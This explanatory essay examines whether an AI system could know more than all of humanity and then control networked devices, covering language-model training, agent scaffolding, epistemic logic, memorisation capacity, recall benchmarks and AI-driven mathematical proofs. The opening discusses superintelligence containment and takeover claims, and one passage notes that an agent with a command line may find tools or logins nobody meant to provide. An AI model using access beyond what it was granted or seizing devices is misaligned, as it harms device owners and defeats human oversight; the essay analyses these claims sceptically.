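# Could an AI system know more than all of humanity, and could it then control connected devices?

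## The claim and its separate parts

Artificial superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best humans in nearly all fields of thought. A common claim in press releases, interviews and news stories is that such a system could come to know more than all people together, write its own programs, access the world's data, and take over networked machines before anyone could stop it.

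The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, a German research institute, made a short version of the claim in a press release on 11 January 2021, *Computer Scientists* (2021). The institute asked readers to suppose that someone had programmed an AI system that was more intelligent than humans and could learn independently. With an Internet connection, the system "may have access to all the data of humanity", and it could "replace all existing programs" and take control of every machine online. The Max Planck Society, the institute's parent body, published the same text under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

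The institute introduces everything about data and machines with the word "suppose" and offers no argument for it. It was reporting a mathematical result. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no single program can decide, for every possible AI system, whether it will harm people. The paper defines a superintelligent machine as one that receives the state of the world as input and can act on the world, so it assumes both access and action. It does not show how an AI could seize every machine online, although the institute's wording can give that impression.

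The claim also changes its nouns from one telling to the next. The institute wrote of access to data, which is a different thing from knowledge. Elon Musk's version, as Fortune reported it, is about intelligence: by 2030 AI will "exceed the intelligence of all humans combined". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares advanced AI to a country of geniuses, and Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's suggestion that such a country, if hostile, could build an army of robots or take over connected infrastructure and devices. It helps to pull these apart into five statements:

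1. An AI system could know more than humanity.
2. It could write whatever programs it needs.
3. It could reach vast stores of data.
4. It could get there faster than people can respond.
5. It could then control networked devices against their owners' wishes.

None of these implies the next. A machine built to win *Jeopardy!*, the American quiz show, needs an enormous number of facts but no ability to write software, and adding more facts would not give it that ability. Skill at programming does not provide data. A system on a computer with no network connection might write a flawless program for searching hospital records and have no records to search. Access to data does not guarantee speed. Search engines reach billions of web pages, but they grew over years, slowly enough for courts and competitors to react. Speed does not guarantee control either. A program might go from beginner to world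 champion at chess in a night and still be unable to open a front door, because the lock opens only with the right code.

Controlling devices also does not require knowing more than humanity. A dismissed employee whose password still works can switch off a factory's pumps with little knowledge, because somebody forgot to withdraw the employee's authority, which is the permission to give commands to a device or computer.

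The whole story is true only if all five statements are true. If each is 80% likely, given that the ones before it are true, the probability of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. These inputs are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Losing control of devices is only part of the story, so it is at least as likely as the whole. It could be much more likely, since a system might misuse devices without superhuman knowledge. Showing that no AI system will ever know more than humanity would therefore refute the whole story but leave open whether an AI system could take control of devices.

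### How the systems work

Today's leading AI systems are built around a language model, a program that predicts text. Engineers start with a neural network instead of coding the model's abilities line by line. The network consists of layers of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight.

In rough outline, during training the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A training program compares those probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly so that word would have received a higher probability. It then repeats this with more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, this first stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of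 examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Learning to predict text can produce something like knowledge. To put a high probability on the right word after "The capital of Kenya is", a network must somehow encode in its weights that the capital is Nairobi, and to finish a line of computer code it must encode something about how code works. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

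Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. If the model gave the right word a probability *p*, its loss on that word is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The model's loss on a long text is the average over its words, and raising *e* to the power of that average (with natural logarithms) gives its perplexity. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as though it were picking blindly among four equally likely words. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text. Better predictions allow text to be stored in fewer bits, because a word with probability 1/4 takes two bits and a word with probability 1/2 takes one.

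In November 2026 OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the same data to support the claim in its title. But the test text was OpenAI's own code, so the trend bears much more directly on whether AI systems can write programs than on how much they know about medicine or history.

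Predicting text can also produce falsehoods, which matters for any claim about what a model knows. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) points out that fluent text is easier to produce than factual text. A model can present an invention, which researchers call a hallucination, in the same confident tone as a fact.

After pre-training, a model can only continue text, and it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they use selected examples from the field they care about, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards outputs that meet some standard, penalises those that don't, and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. The standard may come from people who say which of two answers they prefer.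 For mathematics and programming, it can be an automatic check that the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. Kaplan credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. A model's skill at programming therefore comes partly from deliberate training, not just from the text used in pre-training.

Running a finished model, which is called inference, is separate from training it. The model takes in text and produces text, and its weights don't change. An essay from the University of Sydney describes a model between prompts as "just a static mathematical object". The training text, however, is more than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes. (Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for seventy years would get through about 3 billion words, so a thousand lifetimes come to about 3 trillion.) Unlike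 the system in the 2021 press release, which learns independently, a current model ordinarily learns nothing lasting from a conversation. Its developers keep it up to date by fine-tuning it further or connecting it to databases of recent facts. But because a finished model is a file of numbers, it can be copied in a way a human expert can't. Its developer can run as many copies at once as the hardware allows, each with everything the model learned in training.

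The amount of computation used during inference can also vary. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, which uses more computation and lets them solve harder problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark that lives high up until somebody grinds it and stays dry until somebody drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended that answer. A reasoning system considered a pencil and a candle, rejected both, and answered "a coffee bean".

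So far the model has only produced text. The United Nations panel defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal. The tools come from scaffolding, the ordinary software around the model. Suppose someone asks an agent to turn down the heating. The scaffolding sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model writes a line in an agreed format that names the thermostat and a temperature. The scaffolding reads the line, sends the command to the thermostat using the owner's login, and adds the thermostat's reply to the model's input. The model then writes its next line, and the loop repeats until the task ends.

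The same loop works with a web browser, a file that serves as memory, or a command line, where typed instructions operate the whole computer. Access to data and control of devices depend on the tools and logins the agent can use. A larger model, or one trained on more text, does not automatically have these. But a command line is a very general tool, and an agent that has one may be able to find other tools or logins that nobody meant to provide.

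All of this takes compute, which means both the hardware and the number of calculations it performs. Acquiring the compute, data and specialised labour to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Compute is also concentrated. The United Nations panel cites estimates that 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. This matters for the claim about speed because an AI system that designs a better successor still needs to train it on chips that somebody else owns.

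As of December 2026, the strongest public systems, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, converse fluently, reason at expert level in mathematics and science, and write working software. They also work as agents for hours at a time and can direct teams of other agents. In July the United Nations panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months, and it expected agents to take on work that occupies a human programmer for days. The best systems now often finish tasks of a day or more. They also help build their own successors, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have begun to automate more of that process. Their failures can be strange. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, quoted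 a tester who had asked Astra to make a new video game level. After two hours, Astra stopped and asked which of two obscurely named video files one of its own reviewing agents should write to.

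## What it would mean to know more than all of humanity

People who say that an AI system could know more than all of humanity rarely explain what they count as humanity's knowledge. They may mean every fact that at least one person knows, or everything people could work out together. They can't mean only the facts that every living person knows, because newborn babies know almost nothing. The first two differ greatly in size, so an AI system might exceed one and fall far short of the other.

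### What a group knows

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, defines these ideas exactly. It starts from possible worlds, or ways things might be. A person knows a statement if it is true in every world that the person's information leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in the yard but can't see whether a dog that never barks is there too. Her information leaves open two worlds, one with a dog and one without. Both contain a hen, so Zoe knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

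Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi extend this to groups in *Introduction and Overview*, the first chapter of their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members could deduce it by pooling what they know, even if no member knows it alone.

Suppose Ann drives a lorry that carries vaccine, and Bob is a pharmacist. Let *p* be "the lorry's refrigerator failed last night" and *q* be "the vaccine is spoiled". Ann knows *p* but has no idea how much warmth the vaccine can stand. Bob knows that *p* implies *q* but hasn't heard about the refrigerator. There are four possible worlds:

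| World | Open for Ann? | Open for Bob? | Open for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* and *q* | yes | yes | yes |
| *p* but not *q* | yes | no | no |
| *q* but not *p* | no | yes | no |
| neither | no | yes | no |

Ann doesn't know *q*, because she can't rule out the second world. Bob doesn't know it either, because he can't rule out the fourth. When they combine their information, they can rule out every world that either of them could rule out alone. That leaves only the first world, where *q* is true, so the pair has distributed knowledge that the vaccine is spoiled.

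If Ann and Bob never speak, a patient may still receive the vaccine. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025) point out in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* that distributed knowledge is hypothetical. A group has it if its members could combine what they know, even if they never do. An AI system that read both the lorry's temperature log and the pharmacist's manual could conclude *q* at once. It would then know something that no person knew, without having any information that people lacked.

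Logicians disagree about what pooling knowledge involves, and Galimullin and Kuijer compare twelve definitions. Under the most common one, used in the table, the group can rule out a world if any member can. A rival definition counts only what follows from statements the members could make to one another in the language of the logic. A group can know more under the first definition because it allows any way of sharing information, and Galimullin and Kuijer mention merging databases or neural networks. So the size of humanity's pooled knowledge depends partly on whether it includes what people know but can't put into words.

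Common knowledge is far more demanding, because everyone in the group must know the fact, everyone must know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Fagin and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle about muddy children. In the two-child version, each child has mud on their forehead and can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both could already see, and asks whether either knows if their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each has reasoned that a child who saw a clean forehead would have said yes the first time. They could not have worked this out without the announcement, which told them nothing new about the mud but let each know that the other knew at least one of them was muddy.

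The computer scientist John McCarthy described common knowledge as what "any fool" knows. Fagin and colleagues compare a group's distributed knowledge to what a "wise man" would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member knows. Any adult who reads a newspaper knows more than humanity's common knowledge, so the claim about AI is interesting only if it refers to something closer to distributed knowledge.

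Under the possible-worlds definition, however, the wise man knows too much, because anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Logicians call this logical omniscience. For example, everyone who has learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win, since the rules determine the answer. The logician Jaakko Hintikka objected in 1962 that a person may fail to see that one statement follows from another. One remedy that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes is to distinguish implicit knowledge, which includes all those consequences, from explicit knowledge, which also requires awareness.

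If an AI system learned everything from people and then only drew valid conclusions, it could never exceed humanity's implicit distributed knowledge, however clever it was, without observing something new. But it could go far beyond what people know explicitly, which is what most people seem to mean by knowing more than all of humanity.

Real people also hold false and conflicting beliefs, which makes pooling their knowledge harder than it was for Ann and Bob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant had a duty not to do something and whether the defendant did it. The defendant is liable only if both are true. The first judge thinks both are true, the second thinks only that the defendant had the duty, and the third thinks only that the defendant did the act. By majority vote, the defendant had the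 duty and did the act but is not liable, so the court contradicts itself even though each judge's views are consistent. Merging everything people have written could produce similar contradictions.

Pooling judgments can also make a group more reliable than its members. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. With three people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 101 such people, it is right about 98% of the time. The gain shrinks or disappears when people copy each other, because their votes are no longer independent.

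### Skills, places and groups

So far knowledge has meant knowing that something is true. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) described another kind, writing that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may have a wrong theory about it. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still be unable to recognise it in a patient. Most of us can pick out a friend in a crowd, although any description we could give would fit millions of other people.

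People can teach such skills, but Polanyi argued that the teacher's instructions leave a gap, which the pupil has to close by practising. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher couldn't tell them.

That reply is weaker support than it may seem for the view that machines can't acquire tacit knowledge. A neural network that learns to recognise faces from labelled photographs also works from examples, and nobody has to write down the rule. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI increasingly extracts tacit know-how in this way, for instance from transcripts and eye-tracking records of experts at work. I think tacit knowledge is out of an AI system's reach mainly where it leaves no record to learn from, as is probably the case with a machinist's feel for one old lathe.

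Knowing how to do something also depends on being able to do it. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes two doctors and a patient with a rare symptom. Only the first doctor's hospital can run the test that reveals the cause, and only the second doctor can read the result and prescribe the right medicine. Neither doctor knows how to cure the patient alone, but together they can. An AI system that had read everything both doctors had read would still need someone to run the test.

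In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) was concerned with facts that are easy to state but hard to collect, which he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone next week. Hayek argued that no central planner could gather all this. Statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

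Prices help people respond to a shortage without anyone knowing all the relevant facts. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and users all over the world use less of it, though hardly any of them know why.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's argument by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and by letting a central office process far more of it. A shopkeeper might once have known best which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but they argue that machine learning systems at Walmart's headquarters can now reverse that advantage by using detailed sales data. Sales data don't show, however, that a customer has left the last tub in the wrong aisle. A camera might, but someone would have to install and connect it. Greater intelligence can help a system guess such facts, but the system usually needs a local source of information to know them.

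Philosophers also disagree about whether a group can already know something that none of its members knows, without any further pooling of their knowledge. Summativists hold that a group's knowledge consists only of its members' knowledge. Non-summativists point to cases such as the USS Palau, a US Navy ship whose crew divided up the work of navigation. They say the crew as a whole knew the ship's position and kept it on course, even though no single sailor knew the position.

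In *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, Hiller and Randall defend the second view against the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In one of Lackey's cases, the 47 members of a United Nations commission separately enter data into a computer. The computer calculates that a birth rate is rising and sends the result to a newspaper before any member has seen it. Lackey denies that the commission knows this, because its members would ignore the result if they had to vote on a related policy. Hiller and Randall reply that the commission could arrange in advance for its vote to follow the computer's result. The commission would then act on the information even though no member was aware of it.

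If their view is right, a group's computers can be part of what makes it know things, so an AI system that people use can add to humanity's own knowledge. Saying that the system knows more than humanity would then be like saying that a navigator knows more than a crew that includes the navigator. A useful comparison has to exclude the system and its results from humanity's side and specify which other tools people may use.

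### Storage, access and intelligence

A system stores information if it keeps a record of it, and has access if it can retrieve the record. To know something in the sense that matters here, it must have the right answer for good reasons and be able to use it. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems, including unfamiliar ones. (Fagin and colleagues use a looser notion of knowledge, which they apply even to wires in a computer and which doesn't require an agent to answer questions. That is useful for analysing networks, but it would make the claim about AI almost impossible to test.)

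A library stores more information than anyone could learn in a lifetime. It may keep a medical textbook from 1850 beside a current one, but it can't judge which one a patient should trust. If knowing requires that kind of judgment, a library knows nothing, although its librarians may know a lot.

A traditional search engine, which returns a list of pages, gives people access to information. It can find a page with the correct dose of a medicine in a fraction of a second, but it can also find one with the wrong dose, and the reader still has to decide which is right.

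A shop assistant who has just noticed that the third shelf is empty knows something that no library has recorded and no search engine can find. That fact may be more useful to a customer than the whole library until somebody refills the shelf, after which it is useless.

A mathematician who knows little outside one narrow field might still prove theorems that nobody had proved before. That takes intelligence, but it only requires knowing a modest number of facts. Each theorem already followed from the axioms, so proving it adds to what people know explicitly without adding to humanity's implicit knowledge.

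A language model with a search tool shares something with all of these except the shop assistant. Its weights encode a great deal of what people have written, the tool gives it access to more, and it can solve some problems it has never seen before. Unlike the shop assistant, it can't see the shelf unless somebody gives it a way to look.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways in which a system could far exceed human minds. The definitions used here come from entries by Pablo and Leo on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. If it ran a thousand times as fast, it could get through seventy years of reading in under a month, but it would still have to wait a year for the results of a year-long experiment.

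A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. It is well suited to making distributed knowledge explicit, because its members can divide up the reading and compare notes. Ann and Bob would have known about the vaccine if they had been parts of such a system.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. It might see in one step what a thousand ordinary researchers would miss. None of the three definitions requires a minimum amount of knowledge, so a superintelligence could begin with fewer facts than a well-read adult, though it would probably soon know more if it had access to a library.

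### Four readings of the claim

The word "more" is ambiguous. It could mean that the system knows everything people know and something else, in which case a single thing that someone knows and the system doesn't would refute the claim. Or it could mean that the system knows a larger amount. Nobody can count facts, because every fact implies endless others, so a tester has to choose a set of questions and compare scores, and the result will depend on which questions are chosen.

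**The system knows more than any one person.** This is the weakest reading, and it is reasonable only as a claim about how much the system knows, since everyone knows things about their own day that no system does. Testers could establish it by giving the system and a range of very knowledgeable people the same questions from every field. The system wouldn't need to beat specialists at their own subjects. A specialist who scored 95% in one field and 10% in each of 99 others would average about 11%, so a system that scored 50% in every field would do better overall without being an expert in any of them.

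**The system covers most of what people have recorded.** Testing this would require asking questions about a random sample of the whole record, including small languages, old archives and private databases. A thousand questions would be enough to estimate the system's score to within about three percentage points. Drawing the sample would be harder, because no catalogue lists everything that people have recorded, and a sample from the public web would inflate the score of a system trained on it. Testers would also have to decide whether the system may search while it answers, in which case the test would measure access as well as knowledge. And since records contain errors, a system that repeated them all faithfully would score well on coverage even though many of its answers could be false.

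**The system exceeds all that people know, recorded or not.** Testers would have to sample people as well as documents. They might pick people at random around the world and ask each for questions that the person can answer and somebody can check, such as which neighbour has a spare key. They would also need practical tests for skills that people can't describe. If each of eight billion people knew only a hundred current facts that nobody had recorded (an invented figure, but one that seems low), that would make up to 800 billion facts, many of them out of date within a week. The system might make up for missing many of these by knowing things that no person knows. To show that, testers would also have to draw questions from what the system knows, see how many of them people could answer, and decide how much weight to give a fact about someone's empty shelf compared with a law of physics.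 High scores on written examinations would be very weak evidence that a system knows more than humanity in this sense.

**The system can find out what humanity together could not.** This is a claim about ability, so a system could meet it while knowing nothing about anyone's neighbours. A discovery that no person had made is evidence, but it doesn't by itself show that people could not have made it, because they may never have tried. The evidence would be stronger if many capable people had worked on the problem for decades, and stronger still if the system solved a list of such problems that independent experts had chosen in advance.

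"Could not" also needs a limit on time and tools. With enough centuries and paper, people could do by hand any calculation that a computer finishes, so without a limit the claim would be false for almost every result a computer reaches by calculation alone. With a limit, narrow versions are already true. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list protein structure prediction and fraud detection among the areas where AI finds patterns that no human could feasibly enumerate. The broad version would require a system to reach results in nearly all fields that people could not, even if they cooperated well and had every tool except the system itself.

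## How much AI systems know now, and what they can do with it

A language model's knowledge has to fit in its weights, and researchers have measured roughly how much fits. Their results matter for the second reading of the claim, that a system covers most of what people have recorded, because that record might be too big to fit.

### How much fits in the weights

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models only on short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Nearly all the details were drawn at random, so Allen-Zhu and Li could calculate how much information each one carried. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities (12 months, 28 days, 200 years), which comes to about 16 bits, or the answers to about 16 yes-or-no questions.

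The models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, nearly all of them weights. Storing one birth date takes about eight parameters. The result held for models of many sizes, if each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. Facts that appeared only 100 times needed about twice as many parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store up to 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimated to be more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

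Real training text is messier than invented biographies. When seven-eighths of the text was junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge from facts that appeared 100 times as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text recovered most of the loss.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Models with about 80,000 to 7 million parameters stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns instead. This can save capacity, because a model that has learned to add doesn't need to store the answer to every sum.

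*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels, so the figure depends a good deal on the set-up. The models Morris and colleagues measured were also more than 100,000 times smaller than a model with a trillion parameters. If the 3.6-bit figure still holds at that size, a trillion parameters can store 3.6 trillion bits, or 0.45 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. The total would be 0.25 terabytes at 2 bits per parameter and 0.1 terabytes at 0.8 bits.

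The public record is much larger. An updated version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the part of the web that search engines index held about 510 trillion tokens of text in 2024, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. A token is a word or a piece of one. At four bytes per token, the central estimate is about 2,000 terabytes, some 4,500 times what the trillion-parameter model could store.

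That comparison understates how much of the web's knowledge the model could hold, because most text uses many words to convey little. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that Wikipedia and the textbooks contain 20.5 billion words but fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is under 0.7 bits per word. At that density, the roughly 400 trillion words on the indexed web would contain up to 35 terabytes of knowledge, still about 77 times what a trillion-parameter model can hold. But web pages often repeat one another, and few are as dense as a textbook, so the distinct facts on them may take up far less room. A trillion-parameter model can't hold the public web word for word, but whether it could hold most of the facts there is an open question.

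In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested what trained models could recall. Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, on facts such as the founding year of a minor museum or the specialty of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't work out such answers from other facts, so it has to have stored them.

Li used 93 models whose developers had published their sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of size, so making a model ten times larger added about the same number of points whether it started at 1 billion parameters or 100 billion. Newer models did no detectably better than older ones of the same size, whereas developers have learned to make ever smaller models reason well. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the specialty and one real work of a researcher whose papers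 had 10 to 50 citations.

The largest models are still getting better at recalling obscure facts. Li used to ask each new model about a hacking contest at the University of Science and Technology of China. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could identify the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. By April 2026, several models could list specific challenges from consecutive years.

### What search adds, and what it can't reach

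A system doesn't have to remember what it can look up. With a search tool, even a small model can find the founding year of an obscure museum in one query, if it is online. Memory is still useful, though. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model must understand context and acronyms to search efficiently. For example, a model that doesn't know that "PE" in a hospital note usually means pulmonary embolism might retrieve pages about physical education.

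Search engines also miss a great deal of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and other content platforms hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens and that messaging apps hold about as much, which would make each roughly twice the size of the indexed web. They doubt that developers could use much of it. Training on people's messages would gravely violate their privacy and probably bring lawsuits. The text is also likely to be of lower quality, and the companies that hold it have little reason to share it.

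That estimate excludes company files, medical records and unscanned paper archives. An agent with the right login could read some of them. A search tool can't find things that nobody has written down, such as which neighbour has a spare key.

This last category is the main obstacle to the third reading, in which a system's knowledge exceeds everything people know, recorded or not. Villalobos and colleagues think that to surpass human knowledge of the real world, AI models will probably have to learn from it at some point, through their own observations or experiments. Cameras, sensors and conversations with users already give systems some of this real-world information. Nobody has tried to measure how much, and no current test samples what people know but haven't recorded.

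### How well the systems recall facts

Some tests measure how well models recall recorded knowledge. SimpleQA, one of the earlier ones, is a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Jackson and colleagues at the independent tester Artificial Analysis built on its scoring for a harder test called AA-Omniscience. An automated system drew 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. The questions were meant to be so hard that only an expert in the field could answer them. Models had to answer without tools and were told to answer only if they were confident.

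A correct answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and a partly correct answer or an abstention adds nothing. The net score is the total divided by the number of questions, multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100. In November 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with 79% of answers correct and a net score of 67, which means that about 12% of its answers were wrong. The same arithmetic gives approximate figures for some of the earlier models:

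| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026, harder | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The best accuracy on one test doubled in a year, even though the test had become harder. Fable 5.2 was told to answer only if confident, but about one in eight of its definite answers was wrong. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to more than half and no definite answer to the rest.

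Other systems are much more cautious. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right. But a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, and any model could reach 0% by declining every question.

Refusals can also hide what a model knows. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than 5.2, scored 53% on it while refusing 9% of the questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. That score was a record at the time, and it means the model correctly answered about 58% of the questions it did not refuse. Refusals affected its score far more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model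 scored 93% when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 56% when the testers counted those questions as failures.

On GPQA, experts with doctorates score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis. Nobody has published a human score for AA-Omniscience, but even an outstanding specialist in one of its 42 topics would probably score low overall. So the first reading, that a system knows more than any one person, is true if it means scoring higher on written questions from many fields, and it would still be true if the system's score were halved.

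The second reading is harder to judge from these tests. Jackson and colleagues chose economically important topics and authoritative sources, which leaves out parish registers, small languages and most of what people post online. Li's questions come closer to testing knowledge of obscure records, and models did badly on them without search. With search, a good system can probably answer most questions about the public web, though it may sometimes rely on the wrong page. There is no good evidence that it covers most of what people have recorded, and this is unlikely because so much of that record is private.

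### New knowledge

The fourth reading is that an AI system can discover things that all of humanity together could not. A year or two ago, there was little evidence for this outside a few narrow uses, but in 2026 AI systems solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

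By July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had been found with Anthropic's Fable. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to move each point in a space to another. A certain determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it takes little more than computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place, which proves that no map can undo it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called it extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

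Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up" and reach infinite speed under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had found a case in which it does. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called this by far the most important proof an AI model had produced. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reported that the agents took 88 hours and that the blowup occurs under a smooth outside force. If all the agents ran the whole time, they did about a hundred years of continuous work in total.

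People disagree about how much of this AI did on its own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a related problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Scientific American reported that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking on the proof after learning which method he and Alpöge were using, and that OpenAI denied this. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI to prove that blowup can also happen with no outside force.

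The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is older than any of these. It says that, apart from some simple known cases, all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero lie on one line. The positions of those points govern how the prime numbers are spread out. In August Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the share of the points proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as not expecting Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof, discovered with Claude.

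The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026). Someone who read a hundred pages a day would need almost seven years to finish it. Mathematicians could be sure of it within a day because Alpöge had written it in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof against the rules of logic.

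A valid proof is no use if it proves the wrong statement, so the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The paper also reports that dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines of code and got the same result. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

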